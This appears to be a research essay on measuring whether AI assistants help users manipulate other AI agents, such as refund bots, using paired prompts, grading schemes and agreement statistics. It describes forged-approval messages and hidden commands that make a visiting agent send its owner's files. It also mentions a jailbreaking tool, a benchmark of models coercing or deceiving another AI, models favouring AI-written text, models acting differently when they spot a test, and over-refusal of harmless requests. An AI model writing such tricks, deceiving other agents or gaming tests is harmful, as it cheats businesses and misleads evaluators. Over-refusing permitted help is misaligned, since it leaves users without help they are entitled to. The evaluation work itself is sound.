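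Suppose model A obeys 2% of planted instructions but writes 90% of the tricks users request for use on other AI systems, while model B obeys 30% and writes 10%. An injection benchmark would rank A as much safer. That ranking is right for a retailer choosing a model to run its refund bot, but the retailer would prefer its customers to use B, which is less likely to help them trick the bot.

No published study seems to have directly measured how often assistants agree to help users manipulate other people's AI agents. The nearest evidence is incidental. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on an automated jailbreaking tool, reports that most instruction-tuned models tried as attackers refused the role. But the tool's goals include content such as a defamatory article, so the models may have objected to that content rather than to tricking another model. Erdem, by contrast, got no lasting refusals in a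 supposedly authorised test. Neither study tested a request like writing a polite note to a refund bot.

### What over-refusal research offers

Research on over-refusal has already produced most of the methods a study of consistency would need. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing as little as possible. For instance, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models reacted too strongly to particular words.

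*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. One model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones that still looked risky, and three other models voted on which were really harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match).

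In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no relation between how they handled harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones (a correlation of −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of harmful ones. Part of the difference from Cui and colleagues' result comes from the scoring. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply to a harmful request as a failure only if the reply was itself harmful, whereas Cui and colleagues measured how often models rejected such requests. The two studies also tested different models. Still, the newer result is a good reason to doubt that an assistant can refuse harmful requests only by refusing harmless ones too.

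These test sets are becoming less useful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that six recent models score almost perfectly on the classic ones. *DDOR* (2026), which generates new over-refusal tests, points out that the hard subset of OR-Bench includes a question about making illicit funds look legitimate, which a model is right to refuse.

The best template for a test of refund tricks is a biology benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and the requests in each set are meant to differ only in how dangerous the protein is. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To see whether a model refuses the right requests, the researchers subtracted its refusal rate on harmless proteins from its rate on dangerous ones. Grok 4.20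 scored highest on this measure, at 79 percentage points, though it ranked seventh in overall refusals. The benchmark also includes 15 requests that every model should refuse, and three models refused hardly any of them.

The matching is slightly looser than it sounds. In the sample set that Weidener and colleagues print, the harmless and dangerous versions also name different software and ask for different binding strengths. These differences may not matter much for proteins, but in a request about a refund bot, a one-word difference could change the answer.

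### Paired prompts for the six cases

*Paired prompts* are two requests that are identical except for one fact. If a model answers them differently, the reason is either that fact or chance. The table below varies five facts, using the cases from the start.

| Fact varied | Case | One version | Other version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | The two refunds | The retailer owes her the money | The retailer owes her nothing | Yes, at least in the honest help on offer |
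| Authorisation | The developer's bot | She runs the bot | She is a customer of the shop that runs it | Yes |
| Tailoring to a live target | The résumé | Text for an invented screener in a test | Text for a named employer's screener | Yes |
| Human or AI target | The refused refund | A clerk will read the message | A bot will read it | Probably not much |
| Who made the target | The product page | The shopping agent runs on a model from the assistant's developer | It runs on a rival's model | No |

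Two requests from the sixth case, the author's website, can serve as controls. Every model should help him write a visible notice asking scrapers to leave, and none should write a hidden command that makes a visiting agent send him its owner's files.

To test the effect of *entitlement*, both customers should ask for the same trick, such as a note falsely saying that head office has approved the refund. The note is a lie in both versions, so if the model writes it only for the customer who is owed money, entitlement must explain the difference.

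Claiming *authorisation* may make models refuse more often, not less. When Kucherenko and colleagues added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or supreme court counsel, three of their four models refused significantly more harmless requests. Campbell and colleagues saw the same pattern, but the students in their data chose when to mention their role, whereas Kucherenko and colleagues tested the same prompts with and without the sentence. Kucherenko and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant job, so any mention of courts might have had the same effect. Both versions in the bot test should therefore include a sentence of about the same length about who runs the bot.

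For *tailoring*, both versions should ask for finished text. If one asked for an explanation and the other for a finished message, that difference would probably affect the models' responses far more than any other. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* describes 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code. When the researcher rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263.

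XSTest suggests a reason to test *human or AI target*. Some of its prompts are safe because the target is a computer process or a weed, not a person. A model that overgeneralizes from such prompts might write a forged approval to fool a bot but refuse to write the same one to fool a clerk, although the retailer loses $80 either way. The test has to use a trick that could fool either target, which rules out invisible commands.

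### Whether models favour other AIs

The last row of the table tests for favouritism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges tended to score their own summaries above other writers' summaries, even when people thought them equally good. Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that models choosing between two products more often picked the one whose description an AI had written. Both results concern preferences for certain text, which a model could have without protecting other AI systems.

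*coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer. It describes a benchmark in which a model works in an office and depends on another AI worker, Atlas, for a piece of work. The benchmark measures whether the model coerces or deceives Atlas without being told to. The model is acting for itself rather than helping a user, so the benchmark doesn't show how an assistant would treat a request to trick its developer's bots. Together these studies are little more than a reason to check.

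Testing whether an assistant favours bots that run on its own model requires at least two assistants. Suppose Claude refuses 60% of requests to trick bots that run on Claude and 40% of requests to trick bots that run on ChatGPT's model. If ChatGPT also refuses 60% and 40%, respectively, both assistants are more cautious about Claude-based bots, so the gap isn't favouritism. If ChatGPT instead refuses 40% and 60%, each assistant favours bots that run on its own model by 20 percentage points.

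Even then, Claude could be following Anthropic's usage policy rather than acting out of loyalty. The policy is more explicit about attacks on Anthropic's own products.

### Scoring the answers

Four grades cover most answers to the customer with the faulty coat:

- *refusal*: the assistant gives her nothing she can use
- *partial help*: it describes the trick or drafts some of it, but leaves real work to her
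- *honest alternative*: it declines the trick and writes a proper claim with her order number and the shop's terms
- *full help*: it writes a trick that she can send

An answer that contains both the proper claim and the trick counts as full help.

Most existing scales have no grade for the honest alternative, though it may be the best answer available for someone with a genuine claim. XSTest counts an answer that only suggests something else as a full refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) covers manipulation and fraud among its ten topics, but its four grades run from full refusal to full compliance. In one request from the stress-testing study, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges rated all the answers as equally compliant.

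Refusals also differ in whether and how the model explains them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that the models gave no reason in 23% of their refusals and appealed to ethics in 70%. A customer who learns that the assistant objects to the forged approval can ask for an honest letter instead, so the tester should record the reason as well as the grade.

A model can appear to help without actually doing so. In the *ATTCK-R* tests, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes filled in the attacker's form correctly without attempting an attack. A tester can catch this by sending a sample of the model's tricks to a test copy of a refund bot.

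### Two calculations

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 customers who are owed a refund and 50 of 100 who aren't. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.068.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 7 to 33 points. So entitlement probably affects this model's answers, but the effect could be slight or very large.

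This calculation treats the 200 requests as unrelated, which discards the information in the pairing. Suppose they form 100 pairs, and the model refuses both versions in 30 pairs, refuses only the customer without a claim in 20, and helps both in 50. The refusal rates are still 30% and 50%, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 12 to 28 points, because the model never helped only the customer without a claim.

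The pairs should use different stories, with different goods, prices and shops. Sending one pair a hundred times would mostly show how the model treats that one story. A tester who compares five facts across ten models makes 50 comparisons, and two or three would look significant by chance even if none of the facts mattered.

The other calculation concerns agreement. Two models answer the same 100 prompts. Both comply with 50, both refuse 20, and they split the other 30 evenly, so that each complies alone on 15. They agree on 70%, which sounds like a lot. But each model complies with 65% of the prompts, and two models that answered at random at that rate would agree on

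0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%

of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the models achieve:

(0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these two models agree only modestly. Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how often the models comply. If both models complied with 70 of 100 prompts and each alone refused 15 of the others, they would agree on 70%, but kappa would be about −0.18. The tester should publish the four counts along with kappa.

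### What can distort the results

A test with thousands of answers needs AI judges, and they are better at spotting refusals than at recognising harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges gave very similar figures for over-refusal but quite different ones for harmful compliance. In the stress-testing study, overall agreement among the three judges was 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Refund tricks are probably harder to judge than average, since a friendly note with one false sentence looks much like an honest complaint. People should grade a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports such a check on 100 answers, in which the researcher's grades matched the judges' in 91% of the cases where the judges agreed with each other.

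System prompts can change the results a lot. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. When Weidener and colleagues tried different system prompts on a small set of requests, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from other companies, but by no more than 7 for the two Claude models. A tester should use the system prompt that customers get, or at least try several.

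A refusal sometimes comes from a separate content filter instead of the model. In *RefusalBench*, this was true of every Anthropic refusal of the 15 clearly harmful requests. The user gets no help either way, but a filter's block isn't evidence of how a customer's claim affects the model's answer, so the tester should count such blocks separately.

Earlier messages in a conversation also affect whether a model complies. After refusing a large request, Claude Opus 5 granted a smaller version of it 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when the user asked for the smaller version first. Three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became less likely to comply after refusing the large request. Even a harmless opening question made all nine models in the study less likely to comply. Each prompt therefore needs a fresh conversation. Real customers often argue after a refusal, so a separate test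 should cover that.

Results also go out of date. Eight of those nine models had names that the company can reassign to a newer version, so anyone who repeats the study may be testing a different model. Versions can differ a lot; Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was much worse than its predecessors at separating dangerous proteins from harmless ones. The rules change too, so testers have to record which edition they used to judge the answers.

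Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Chan expects this problem to grow as models get better at understanding their situation. A model that sees one prompt per conversation can't tell that the prompt is one of a pair, but a tidy request about an invented shop may still look artificial. The tester could add typos and irrelevant details to half the prompts and see whether the answers change. Real requests that users have agreed to share would be better still.

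### Why agreement doesn't make models right

All five OpenAI models in the stress-testing study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of the Spec, which required models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Many people would say the models were right and the Spec was wrong. The models' agreement doesn't help decide between these views, since one company trained them all.

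Answers from different companies' models aren't independent evidence either. The models train on much of the same text, and some train on each other's answers, so they can easily share a mistake. If ten assistants all wrote the false approval for the customer who wore her coat all winter, they would agree perfectly and the retailer would still lose its money.

Models can also disagree for legitimate reasons. If Claude refused to write a trick for the customer with the faulty coat and ChatGPT agreed to write it, each might be following its own company's rules.

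A test that grades answers as right or wrong therefore needs an answer key, and people have to argue for that key on other grounds. For some requests this is easy. An assistant should help with an honest complaint, and it shouldn't help someone reset a stranger's password. For the refused refund, reasonable people may never agree on a key, so the tester can report only whether the debt changed the answer.
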